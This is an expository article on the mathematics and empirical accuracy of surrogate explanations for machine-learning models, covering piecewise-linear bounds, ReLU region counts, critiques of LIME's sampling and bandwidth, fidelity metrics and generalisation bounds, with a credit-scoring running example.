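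One of the test functions is x² + y², with x from 0.5 to 7.5 and y from 0.5 to 3.5. At a tolerance of 0.1, the lower bound from colouring is 35 and the best known surrogate has 55 pieces. The volume argument gives a bound of 34 with almost no computation, but the gap is larger at a tolerance of 0.25, where colouring gives 18 and the volume argument gives 14. The 55 pieces form an 11 by 5 grid, so a reader could view the same surrogate as two curves with 16 segments in total.

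Duguet and colleagues have implemented their bounds only for two inputs, and they say the method must scale better before it can handle more. It is far from handling a credit model with 20 inputs. Someone who builds a regional surrogate for such a model can measure the surrogate's error, but usually cannot tell whether half as many pieces would have been as accurate.

### ReLU networks are already piecewise linear

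A ReLU network is itself piecewise linear, so it always has an exact description in linear pieces. The network is linear on each activation region, which is the set of inputs that produce one pattern of on and off units. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) note in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that, conversely, ReLU networks can represent every continuous piecewise linear function.

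The exact linear function for a single applicant is easy to compute, but the number of regions can make the whole network hard to describe. A network with s units has at most 2^s on/off patterns, though some may never occur. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary, and 100 such boundaries can divide a space of two inputs into up to 5,051 regions. With 20 inputs, the maximum is about 7 × 10²⁰. Even one region can be hard to describe, because defining it may take an inequality for every unit in the network.

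These figures are maximums, and finding the actual number for a given network is hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the network has more than one region, that is, whether it computes anything other than a single linear function. If P and NP differ, as is widely believed, no algorithm can solve either problem efficiently for all networks.

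The answer also depends on what counts as a region. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use. Some count patterns of active units, while others merge neighbouring regions that have the same linear function. Their example network, with six hidden units, has three regions under some definitions and seven under another. So two papers can report different counts for the same network and both be correct.

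*Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) extends this work to a simplified form of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Here, each attention step selects the highest-scoring item, which makes the whole network piecewise linear. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the number of regions. Ordinary attention blends items smoothly, so these bounds do not apply directly to the transformers used in practice.

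A network with many regions can still be easy to understand. A single hidden layer of 80 ReLU units, four for each input, can compute the trillion-piece surrogate for the sum of squares. That network is easy to read because each unit uses only one input. But in a trained network, most units combine many inputs, and the regions rarely reduce to separate charts.

### What depth buys

Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, shows how a small network can produce a large number of useful pieces. The construction uses a tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 over the second half. Applying the tent to its own output gives two teeth, applying it again gives four, and so on. Call the result after k applications g_k. Then

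x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m

equals x² at 2^m + 1 evenly spaced points and joins them with straight lines. Its largest error is 1/4^(m+1).

Each tent takes three ReLU units. Ten of them, or about 30 units, produce 1,024 pieces and an error of about 0.00000024. A network with one hidden layer gains at most one kink per unit, so it would need more than 700 units to match that error. In general, the number of units grows only with log(1/ε) if the network can be as deep as necessary, but as a power of 1/ε if the depth is fixed. The deep network computes the same piecewise linear function with fewer units, but the function still has 1,024 pieces, so a reader who goes through them saves no work.

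Depth helps less with smooth functions in general. Yarotsky considers all functions of d inputs on the unit cube whose partial derivatives up to order n are at most 1 in absolute value. A deep ReLU network can approximate any of them to within ε using on the order of ε^(−d/n)·log(1/ε) weights. Any architecture that can approximate all of them this closely needs at least about ε^(−d/(2n)) weights. For n = 2 and d = 20, the exponents are −10 and −5, so halving the error multiplies even the lower bound by 32.

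The lower limit comes from a counting argument. Place a grid of N^d small bumps in the cube, and let each bump point either up or down. The bumps can be about N^(−n) high without breaking the limit on the derivatives. A ReLU architecture that can approximate all these functions with an error smaller than the bump height must reproduce every combination of ups and downs. An architecture with W weights can do this on at most about W² points. So W² must be at least of order N^d, and setting the bump height to about ε gives the result.

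Yarotsky's limit applies to an architecture that must approximate even the hardest functions in the class. The sum of squares is in a similar class, up to a constant factor, but a deep network can approximate it easily with one small squaring network per input. The limit therefore shows that smoothness alone can't guarantee a compact surrogate when there are many inputs, but not that any particular trained model is hard to approximate.

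### When small decision trees are enough

A surrogate for a classifier has to match only its yes-or-no answers, which might be easier. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study when a decision tree with few levels can do this. Each step of the tree applies a simple test, such as which side of a flat boundary an input falls on. They measure the average error, which is the share of a data distribution on which the tree and the classifier disagree. They assume the family of tests has a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to how many points the tests can label with every combination of answers. Flat boundaries satisfy this condition when the number of input variables is finite.

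For any classifier and any such family of tests, Bressan and colleagues prove that exactly one of three things is true:

1. For some distributions, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the classifier.
2. Some tree gets as close as required under every distribution, but no formula based on the accuracy alone can limit how deep the trees must be.
3. A single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

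This leaves out what most people would expect, which is a depth that has to keep growing slowly as the required accuracy rises.

Their example is a classifier that outputs yes inside a ball of radius 1 and no outside it. If every test uses the same input, no tree can work, because the tests cannot separate points that differ only in the other inputs. If the tests can use flat boundaries at any angle, trees can get arbitrarily close, but a distribution concentrated near the ball's surface can make the required depth arbitrarily large. If there is a margin, with no data between radius 1 and radius 1 + μ, a polytope (a solid with flat faces) fits between the two surfaces and separates the classes perfectly. The number of faces depends on μ and the number of inputs, but not on the distribution.

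The proof has two cases, depending on whether shallow trees can always do slightly better than guessing. In the first case, for some fixed depth, every distribution has a tree of that depth that beats guessing by a set amount. A majority vote among a fixed number of such trees can then match the classifier to any desired accuracy, and the vote can be written as one tree of fixed depth. In the second case, every depth has a hard distribution, on which no tree of that depth beats guessing by that amount. Mixing these distributions, with smaller and smaller shares for the harder ones, produces a distribution that needs deeper trees than any proposed formula gives.

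A tree of fixed depth can still be too large to read, since one with 30 levels can have a billion leaves. The number of faces needed also grows quickly with the number of inputs. In two dimensions, a polygon with eight sides fits inside a margin of 0.1, and one with 23 sides fits inside a margin of 0.01. With 20 inputs and a margin of 0.1, any polytope that fits has at least 170 million faces. Bressan and colleagues prove that suitable trees exist but leave open how to find them or how much data that would take. A lender can seldom assume a margin, because some applicants will have scores close to the threshold.

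### Limits from the length of the shortest program

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) makes broader claims that would apply to explanations of any form. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and assumes that people can understand a function if this length is below some threshold. This length is a questionable measure of readability. A one-line program can compute the sum of squares of any number of inputs, but a short program can also scramble its inputs in a way that no one could follow.

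The central result is that any explanation with a program significantly shorter than the model's shortest program must differ from the model on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition, because if the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, and the model's shortest program could not be longer. The theorem gives no bound on how many inputs they disagree on or by how much.

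Rao then derives a minimum error, equal to the smallest distance between a correct output and any other possible output. For a yes-or-no classifier, this means only that the worst-case error is 1 if the explanation and the model disagree on even one input, including one that no one will ever submit. For a model that returns a score, other possible scores can be arbitrarily close to the correct one, so the minimum error is zero.

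Rao relies on this step to argue that no regulation can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error, and suggests that the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act may be contradictory for complex models. But a complex model can have a simple and very accurate explanation. If someone added an irregular ripple, never larger than a millionth of a point, to the credit model, the shortest program could become arbitrarily long because it would have to store the ripple. The original formula would still be a readable explanation, with an error of at most a millionth of a point.

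Several of the more specific theorems also need correcting. Rao reports that the complexity of explaining a function with Lipschitz constant L grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The proof of the upper bound divides the input space into a grid and stores one value per cell, which shows that this much storage is enough but not that it is necessary. The matching lower bound is stated for every function with Lipschitz constant L, but a constant function is a counterexample because a constant explanation matches it exactly. The theorem that local explanations need only a short program omits the storage needed for the values in different parts of the neighbourhood.

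A weaker version of the lower bound follows from Yarotsky's grid of bumps. There are 2^(N^d) ways to choose which bumps point up, and an explanation whose error is smaller than a bump's height can match only one of them. Since there are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, some of these smooth models have no accurate explanation shorter than about N^d bits, although the argument does not identify which ones.

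Rao's theorem on random functions has a similar problem. It states that, for almost every random assignment of yes or no to all strings of n bits, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is wrong at least a quarter of the time. But an explanation that stores three-quarters of the table and gives the more common answer for the rest is wrong at most an eighth of the time. The proof works only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table's length. Random functions are still very hard to explain, but the limit is less severe than the paper claims.

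Fewer pieces may be enough if the data lie on a surface of lower dimension than the input space. In one of Rao's upper bounds, which assumes that the model has a Lipschitz constant, the pieces have to cover only that surface, so the exponent is the surface's dimension. Rao's example is data with 1,000 inputs that lie close to a ten-dimensional surface. The guarantee does not extend to inputs away from the surface. In the lender's files, rent is always a quarter of income, so the two lie on a single line. A surrogate that is accurate along that line may be badly wrong about an applicant who moves somewhere cheaper.

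## How large is the error of the explanation methods in use?

The bounds so far apply to the best possible linear surrogate, which the methods in use rarely find. These methods fit a linear function to a sample of the model's outputs, and each step can add to the error that curvature makes unavoidable. LIME is a good case to study because researchers have analysed most of its steps separately.

### What each step of LIME adds

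LIME perturbs the input, converts the samples to simpler features, weights them by distance, fits a linear function and keeps only a few features. The settings below are the LIME library's documented defaults for tabular data.

By default, the library perturbs an input by drawing 5,000 artificial inputs around the average of the data, so an applicant far from the average has few samples nearby. The samples are also random, so the explanation varies from run to run. Increasing the number of samples, n, reduces this variation roughly in proportion to 1/√n but does not bring the samples closer to the applicant.

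Some of the samples used to fit a surrogate may describe people who could not exist. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added normally distributed noise to five numerical columns of US census data, and about 73% of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, usually by having a negative capital gain or loss. On a different set of six columns, only 0.2% of the records from LIME's sampler were impossible, but 36% were unusual by a test that flagged 10% of real records. A surrogate fitted to such records partly describes the model's predictions for people it will never score.

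The library then divides each numerical feature into four bins, each with a quarter of the data, and replaces the feature with a yes-or-no value for whether a sample falls in the same bin as the input. Suppose incomes follow a normal distribution with an average of $60,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000. The lowest bin then ends at about $46,500. For the applicant on $40,000, the surrogate gives the same score to everyone in this bin who has the same debt. The credit model's scores for these people differ by up to 71 points, so the surrogate must be wrong by at least 35 points for someone. The best line over the same incomes is wrong by at most 2.7 points.

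The weights make the explanation less local than one might expect. The default bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights shrink with distance, is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. After binning, a typical sample differs from the input on three-quarters of the features, yet it still gets about half the weight of a sample that matches on every feature, however many features there are.

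The fit is a ridge regression, which minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero, slightly if many samples carry substantial weight and severely if few do. The library also keeps at most ten features by default. If a stricter cap removed debt from the credit surrogate, two applicants with the same income but debts of $0 and $10,000 would get the same surrogate score, although the model scores them 30 points apart.

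### How an important feature can disappear

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) tested LIME on a linear model, which a linear surrogate using the original inputs could copy exactly. They simplified LIME by drawing all samples from one normal distribution, measuring distance on the original inputs, and dropping both the penalty and the cap on the number of features.

With many samples, each LIME coefficient is provably close to the model's own weight for that feature (its partial derivative) multiplied by a factor. A feature that the model ignores correctly gets a coefficient near zero, but the factor differs between features. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight more features that had no effect, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. A reader would conclude that x₁ matters almost three times as much as x₂, although they matter equally.

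The factor is the weighted average of the feature among samples inside the input's bin, minus the weighted average among samples outside it. Suppose a lender's linear model adds 10 points for each $10,000 of income, and an applicant earns $50,000. The applicant's bin runs from about $46,500 to $60,000. The table gives the coefficient for being in that bin. The weights are exp(−D²/2ν²), where D is the distance from the applicant and ν is the bandwidth.

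| Bandwidth ν | Average income inside the bin | Average income outside | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $53,030 | $50,760 | +2.3 points |
| $13,900 | $53,260 | $53,260 | 0 |
| $20,000 | $53,380 | $55,930 | −2.5 points |

With a small bandwidth, the weighted sample is centred near the applicant, who is close to the bottom of the bin, so most of the samples outside the bin have lower incomes. With a larger bandwidth, the centre moves towards the overall average of $60,000, and most of the samples outside the bin have higher incomes. At a bandwidth of about $13,900, the centre is in the middle of the bin, the averages inside and outside the bin are equal, and income disappears from the explanation, even though it still adds 10 points per $10,000 in the model.

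Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect on the function 10x₁ − 10x₂. Reducing ν from 1 to 0.53 removed x₂ from the explanation but left x₁ in it, so the cause was not a general lack of nearby samples. A variable can disappear in this way only if the middle of the bin lies between the input and the average of the data.

They also proved that the surrogate's error at the input itself does not, in general, shrink to zero as the number of samples grows. The surrogate scores the applicant as if they were at the weighted average of their bin. With ν at $10,000, that average is $53,030, so the surrogate's score is 3 points too high for an applicant on $50,000. The error comes entirely from the binning, because a straight line would reproduce this model exactly.

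A follow-up paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), analysed the library's default method, which measures distance by counting the features on which a sample falls in a different bin from the point being explained. This distance measure removes the problem in the table. All samples outside the point's income bin lose the same amount of weight for income, so the bandwidth no longer changes their average income. For any model that adds up a separate term for each input, the explanation's coefficients therefore do not depend on the bandwidth. The linear lender's coefficient would be about −8.7 points at every bandwidth. For other models, coefficients can still be zero at certain bandwidths.

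The default method has a different weakness, because its explanation depends only on which bins the input falls in. Apart from random variation, applicants with incomes of $47,000 and $59,000 get the same explanation if their other features fall in the same bins, but applicants with incomes of $46,000 and $47,000 may get very different ones.

LIME is also sensitive to the bandwidth on real data. *Regional Explanations* (2026) applied it to a German credit dataset with 1,000 records and 20 features. A slight change in the bandwidth reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients.

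### Why a smaller neighbourhood can make the fit worse

Shrinking the neighbourhood can make a LIME explanation worse, even though the tangent's error for a smooth model falls with the square of the distance. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME without binning to explain a random forest trained on wine data. When they reduced the bandwidth from the default of 0.75 to 0.1, every coefficient for one of the wines became zero.

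This happens because LIME draws its samples first, without regard to the bandwidth, and weights them afterwards. Shrinking the bandwidth therefore reduces the weight of distant samples without adding new ones near the input. Eventually nearly all the weight is on the input itself, and the regression returns a constant because a constant fits a single point perfectly.

Gaudel and colleagues fix this by drawing samples from a distribution that shrinks with the bandwidth and weighting them equally. If the model is differentiable at the input, the coefficients then approach its gradient as the neighbourhood shrinks. The average R² rose from 0.31 to 0.79 for a small neural network trained on Compas, a dataset about criminal defendants, and from 0.10 to 0.73 for a deep network that classified time series from the FordA dataset. It rose little or not at all for random forests, because their gradient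 is zero almost everywhere.

In their study of the bandwidth, Gaudel and colleagues computed these R² scores on samples that the explainer itself had generated. A method that samples closer to the input has an easier task, which may explain part of its higher score. Their other test avoids this problem by comparing the explanations with the features that a logistic regression on the Compas data was known to use. The new method recovered all of these features on average, and LIME recovered 52%.

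The bandwidth that fits best depends on the input. For three inputs to the same deep network, R² was highest at bandwidths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) describes a related failure with images. LIME divides an image into patches and makes variants by blanking out each patch with probability one half. With 20 patches and a bandwidth of 0.25, a typical variant has ten blank patches and a weight of exp(−160), or about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a variant with one blank patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only about two variants in 100,000 have one blank patch or none.

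With weights this small, the squared errors sum to almost zero, and the penalty on large coefficients dominates the fit. The coefficients are therefore close to zero, and their order depends on which variants LIME drew. Tan and colleagues ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and compared the 20 most important patches between runs using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of patches in both lists by the number in either. The index was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 variants per run, and R² was close to zero.

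Their calculation uses Euclidean distance. The library's default for images is cosine distance, under which a variant missing half its patches is about 0.29 from the original and has a weight of at least 0.25. The collapse therefore comes from combining a small bandwidth with Euclidean distance, and does not affect every use of LIME on images.

Tan and colleagues propose building the weights into the sampling. One version keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the bandwidth, and weights all variants equally. They prove that, for a fixed bandwidth, the number of samples this version needs grows at most with the fifth power of the number of patches. Their upper limit for LIME grows exponentially, but this does not prove that LIME needs that many samples. In the experiments, the new version gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

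At a bandwidth of 0.25, though, that stability is to be expected, because almost every run would fit only copies of the original image and so give the same answer. The chance of removing any given patch is about one in nine million, so the chance that even one patch is missing across 2,048 variants of a 20-patch image is about 0.5%. Another version in the same paper avoids this problem by adding small random changes to the image's features instead of blanking out patches. It also achieved a higher R² than LIME.

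### Measured errors of linear and nonlinear surrogates

If poor sampling causes much of LIME's error, better samples should help even when the surrogate stays linear. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) tested this in *Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity*, the first version of *Beyond Linear Surrogates*. They compared their spline method with LIME and LEMON. LEMON draws samples from a ball around the input and fits a linear function. The spline method uses the same kind of ball but fits a sum of hinge functions, which is a kind of spline.

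Shrestha and colleagues explained naive Bayes classifiers, random forests and neural networks, at six bandwidths each. They measured the root mean squared difference between the surrogate's output and the classifier's probability on 50,000 artificial points near each input. The first version of the paper covers three datasets and reports that the spline method's error was 69.2% lower than LIME's and 37.4% lower than LEMON's. The revised version covers five datasets and reports reductions of 64.8% and 32%.

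LEMON alone reduced LIME's error by 50.8% in the first version and by about 47% in the revised one. Most of the improvement therefore came from better sampling, with the surrogate still linear. The table shows the errors on a credit dataset with 15 features, which only the revised version includes.

| Model and method | Bandwidth 0.1 | Bandwidth 0.5 | Bandwidth 1.0 | Bandwidth 2.9 (LIME's default) |
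|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, LIME | 0.092 | 0.205 | 0.169 | 0.320 |
| Forest, LEMON | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.150 | 0.145 |
| Forest, spline | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.074 | 0.090 |
| Network, LIME | 0.032 | 0.258 | 0.269 | 0.650 |
| Network, LEMON | 0.013 | 0.152 | 0.250 | 0.321 |
| Network, spline | 0.009 | 0.140 | 0.234 | 0.308 |

With its default bandwidth, LIME had an error of 0.650 on the neural network. Returning 0.5 for every applicant would have given a smaller error, because every probability is within 0.5 of 0.5. A linear surrogate's error has no such limit, because its output can go far below 0 or above 1. The comparison also favours the other two methods, since the test points come from the same kind of ball as their samples, while LIME was fitted to samples from a wider region.

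At the default bandwidth, splines cut LEMON's error by more than a third on the forest but by only 4% on the network. This may be because hinges can follow a forest's thresholds more closely than one straight line can. On California housing data, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos raised the fidelity score from 0.297 with a linear surrogate to 0.960 with their smoothed decision trees. On two other datasets, even the trees scored below 0.9.

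### The same surrogate can get different scores

The errors in the table are smallest at the smallest bandwidth, but this alone doesn't show that the explanations there are good. In a small enough neighbourhood the model's output hardly changes, so even a constant would have a small error. Interpreting an error score therefore requires a stated neighbourhood and a baseline to compare the error with.

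Laugel and colleagues fitted LIME's surrogate as usual, then measured how well it matched the model inside a ball chosen independently of the fit. On a dataset of two interlocking half-moons, the match was worse in small balls than in larger ones because the surrogate had picked up global features of the model.

Burger measured how large this difference can be and added a comparison. Burger trained a neural network on 2,000 points from two half-moons and chose 50 inputs where it gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 normally distributed samples around the input and tested it on 4,500 new ones. The comparison was a constant, the average probability in the fitting sample. Burger defines target-model skill as

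skill = 1 − (surrogate's mean squared error / constant's mean squared error)

A skill of 1 is a perfect match with the model, 0 is no better than the constant, and a negative value is worse.

| Distance from the input | Share of test samples | Mean squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
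| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The surrogates had an overall skill of 0.742, but close to the inputs they were supposed to explain, they were only modestly better than a constant. The overall figure is an average that mostly reflects distant points, because most of the samples fall there. All 50 inputs were on the decision surface, where the network's output changes fastest, so the gap between overall and nearby skill may be smaller for other inputs.

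More inputs would make the imbalance far worse. With two inputs, about 4% of the samples fall within 0.3 of the centre. With ten inputs and the same spread in each, the share would be about 1.5 in a billion, and the overall score would contain almost no information about those points. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) raises a similar concern about the features an explanation names. A surrogate can match the model on average over the neighbourhood and still be wrong about the cases that share those features with the input, which are the cases a reader is likely to have in mind.

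Burger also compared sampling methods on real data by explaining the predictions of a random forest, trained on census records, for 250 people. Each surrogate was tested on the 50 real people in held-out data who were most similar to the person being explained. Surrogates trained on similar real records had a mean squared error of 0.0064, compared with 0.0172 for LIME's default sampler. Shuffling the columns of the real records independently left the error almost unchanged, at 0.0066, but changed the most important feature in 20% of the explanations. Drawing a second sample of real records changed it in 8%. Surrogates with nearly identical error can therefore differ in which feature they rank as most important.

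R² has a similar weakness to a raw error, because it also depends on how much the model varies across the test points. In the original credit model, with debt held fixed and incomes spread evenly, the best line for incomes from zero to $100,000 has a root mean squared error of 7.5 points, while the best line for incomes from $90,000 to $100,000 has an error of 0.075 points. R² is 0.94 in both cases, because the scores also vary a hundred times less over the narrower range. A lender given an R² without a range of inputs or a typical error can't tell whether a surrogate is off by a fraction of a point or by enough to change a decision.

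Comparing two fidelity scores requires knowing where the test points came from and how close they were to the input. Burger recommends testing on points not used in the fit, and reporting the error near the input as well as across the whole neighbourhood. The R² that the LIME library returns with each explanation meets neither condition, because the library computes it on the same weighted samples it used for fitting.

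Errors can also be compared only if they use the same measure. Close to the inputs, Burger's surrogates had a mean squared error of 0.109 against the network's probabilities but 0.203 against its yes-or-no outputs. A relative score such as skill or R² should be reported with its baseline, since a weak baseline can make a poor surrogate look good. Papers should also report how the inputs to explain were chosen and how many features each surrogate could use, since extra coefficients usually improve the fit.

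## What does a small error on sampled points say about other points?

Burger's advice to test a surrogate on points not used in the fit has a mathematical basis. Testing on fresh points gives a strong guarantee about the average error over the distribution they came from. Reusing the fitting points gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on how many different surrogates the method could have produced. Neither guarantee limits the error for a particular person, because both concern the average.

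### A surrogate chosen before the test

Suppose that a lender settles on a surrogate, then draws n new applicants at random and measures the gap between surrogate and model for each. The loss can be any measure of the gap that runs from 0 to 1, such as the squared difference between two probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

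true average loss ≤ measured average loss + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For 5,000 applicants and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the last term is about 0.017. The 95% means that the inequality would fail for at most one in 20 such samples. Halving the term takes four times as many applicants. The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the complexity of the model, so the test works as well for a large neural network as for the credit model.

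The term does grow in proportion to the range of the loss. The surrogate built from the gradient at $40,000 can be off by up to 36 points, so its true mean gap could exceed the measured one by 0.62 points. Its squared gap can reach 1,296, so with the same 5,000 applicants the uncertainty in its mean is 22, which is more than the mean squared gap of 13.55 in the earlier table.

For yes-or-no decisions, an exact calculation gives a much tighter bound when disagreements are rare. If the surrogate and the model agree on all 5,000 applicants, the true disagreement rate is at most 0.06% at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses this calculation to bound the difference in error rate between any two classifiers, however complex. The paper compares each of two language models that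 classify product reviews with a version of the same model stored at 4 bits per weight, and obtains bounds of about 2%. The calculation needs only inputs on which to run both classifiers, not the correct answers.

### A surrogate fitted to the same points

Fitting breaks this argument. The method picks a surrogate because its error on the sampled points is low, and some of that low error is luck. A generalisation bound therefore usually has an extra term:

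error on the distribution ≤ training error + complexity term + confidence term

The simplest version assumes that the method chooses from a list of N surrogates fixed in advance. Dividing the 5% risk of failure equally among them replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(N/δ). With a million surrogates and 5,000 points, the allowance rises from 0.017 to 0.041. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, derives bounds for finite lists this way.

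*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the bound that gives simpler candidates a larger share of the risk, so a candidate's allowance depends on the length of its compressed description. A linear surrogate with 20 weights and a constant, stored at 8 bits each, takes 168 bits and has an allowance of 0.11. Twelve such functions on fixed regions together have an allowance of 0.37. A network with ten million weights at the same precision has an allowance of about 74, which is too large to be informative because the loss can never exceed 1.

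Linear functions with arbitrary weights form an infinite class, which no list can cover. Rademacher complexity measures such a class by its ability to fit random labels. Toss a coin for each of m points to label it +1 or −1, find the function in the class whose outputs best match the labels, and average the match over all possible tosses:

R = E[ max over h of (1/m) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the random label of point xᵢ and h is a function in the class. A class with only one function has R = 0, because its function can't be chosen to fit the random labels. If a class can produce every pattern of +1 and −1, then R = 1, and a perfect fit by one of its functions is no evidence that the function will predict new labels.

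For linear functions w·x with weight vectors of length at most a, the best match is a times the length of the average of σᵢxᵢ. The random signs mostly cancel in that average, so if the inputs have length at most r, R is at most ar/√m. With a = r = 1 and m = 5,000, this bound is 0.014. The complexity term in the standard bound is twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses, which for a squared loss is at most a constant times that of the functions.

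LIME avoids much of the difficulty because it draws a new sample for each explanation. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* that the standard bound then applies to each explanation separately, and that drawing more samples tightens it. The guarantee covers the artificial distribution that LIME samples from, which may include people who could not exist. If a lender tested 1,000 explanations on 5,000 fresh points each and wanted all the guarantees to hold at once, the allowance would rise from 0.017 to 0.031.

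Other methods, such as MAPLE and RL-LIM, fit every explanation to the same set of real records and give more weight to those near the input. This avoids using records of people who could not exist. But if the dataset is small, each explanation may have too few nearby records to fit, as Nagarajan and Li (2021) warn in a plain-language article also called *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*.

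*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2019) gives an early bound on the error of local explanations. Its method penalizes a model during training for the error of a linear fit around each training input, which usually improved fidelity by at least 25%. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of the best local linear fit at new inputs is at most its average at n known inputs plus C√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where C is the model's largest variance within any neighbourhood. But the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the model to be chosen without using those n inputs. The penalty trains the model to make this error small at the training inputs, so the bound is sound for held-out inputs but not for training inputs.

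### From separate pieces to overlapping neighbourhoods

Li and colleagues start with a simplified surrogate that divides the inputs into K separate regions and fits a simple function in each. If m points are spread evenly across the regions, each function has m/K of them, and its Rademacher complexity is of order 1/√(m/K), or √(K/m). With 5,000 points, √(K/m) is 0.014 for one region, 0.049 for 12 and 0.08 for 32. It reaches 1 at 5,000 regions, when each function has a single point and can fit any label.

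More pieces therefore reduce the approximation error but raise the complexity. When Hu and colleagues cut their surrogate from 32 regions to 12, the error on test data rose, so in that case the benefit of the extra pieces outweighed the added complexity. With many inputs, there may be no number of pieces that keeps both the approximation error and the complexity low. The sum of squares of 20 inputs needs at least 370,000 convex pieces for a worst-case error of 1% of its range, and a sample of 5,000 points would leave almost all of them empty. The calculation also treats the regions as fixed. A tree that chooses its regions from the same data can fit more chance patterns, which adds to the complexity.

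Counting pieces does not work for local explanations, because every input has its own linear function and the number of pieces is infinite. Explanations for similar applicants are not independent, though, if their neighbourhoods overlap and contain many of the same points. Li and colleagues measure the lack of overlap with what they call the neighbourhood disjointedness factor:

ρ = ∫ √( (1/m) Σ pᵢ(x′)² ) dx′

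where pᵢ is the probability density of the neighbourhood around the i-th sampled point. If all the neighbourhoods are identical, ρ is 1. If no two overlap, it is √m, the largest possible value. The complexity of the whole system of explanations is at most about ρ times that of a single linear function, apart from a logarithmic factor. Since a linear function's complexity is of order 1/√m, the total is of order ρ/√m, and ρ² plays the part of K.

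Li and colleagues consider an intermediate case where each neighbourhood is uniform and contains the same share q of the distribution. Then ρ = 1/√q, and ρ/√m equals 1/√(mq). The product mq is the expected number of sampled points in a neighbourhood, so the complexity depends on the local mass q. With 5,000 points and q = 1%, each neighbourhood contains about 50 points and the complexity is about 0.14, the same as for 100 separate pieces.

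### Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity

The usual measure of a local explanation, neighbourhood fidelity, takes a real input, builds an explanation there and tests it on artificial points nearby. Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity (MNF) reverses the roles. It takes a real input x as the test point, draws a nearby point x′, builds the explanation at x′, and measures how well it predicts the model's output at x:

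MNF = average over x from the data, and x′ from the neighbourhood of x, of (g_x′(x) − f(x))²

Both quantities are errors, despite the name, so smaller is better. With the reversal, every test point comes from the data distribution, which lets Li and colleagues connect the explanation's error with the model's performance on new data.

In the credit model, a tangent built at an income of x′ is off by (x − x′)² at an income of x. If x′ is normally distributed around x with a standard deviation of $10,000, MNF is 3. Doubling the standard deviation to $20,000 raises MNF to 48. But wider neighbourhoods overlap more, so ρ falls as MNF rises.

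### What the two theorems bound

Li and colleagues prove two theorems, which answer different questions. The first limits the model's own prediction error. If all outputs and true outcomes lie between −B and B, then with high probability

model's error on new data ≤ 4 × model's training error + 2 × MNF on new data + 4 × MNF on the training data + 16BρR(ln m + 1) + a confidence term

where the errors are mean squared errors and R is the complexity of the simple functions used as explanations. The proof splits the model's error in two. One part is the gap between the model and the explanations, which MNF measures. The other is the gap between the explanations and the true outcomes, and the explanations are simple enough for a standard bound to apply. The complexity of the model's own class never enters. A model that linear functions can approximate over wide, overlapping neighbourhoods therefore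 gets a better guarantee than one that needs tiny neighbourhoods. Computing the bound takes additional inputs, though not their true outcomes, because one term is MNF on new data.

The second theorem concerns the explanations. For a fixed model,

MNF on new data ≤ MNF on the sample + 8BρR ln m + a confidence term

This theorem extends the measured error of an explanation method to other points. It requires the model and the neighbourhoods to have been chosen using separate data, since otherwise the bound would again depend on the complexity of the model's class. It also concerns the average over all explanations, so it gives no guarantee for any one of them. Existing methods such as MAPLE minimise an error closer to ordinary neighbourhood fidelity, which controls MNF only indirectly.

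The constants are too large for either theorem to guarantee much in practice. For B = 1, linear functions with R = 1/√m, and 5,000 points, the complexity term is about 2.2 in the first theorem and 0.96 in the second, even when the neighbourhoods overlap completely. For comparison, an explanation that always returned zero would have an MNF of at most 1. If ρ equalled m^0.2, reducing the second theorem's term to 0.1 would take about 100 billion points. The theorems are more useful for predicting whether the error should rise or fall when the neighbourhoods change.

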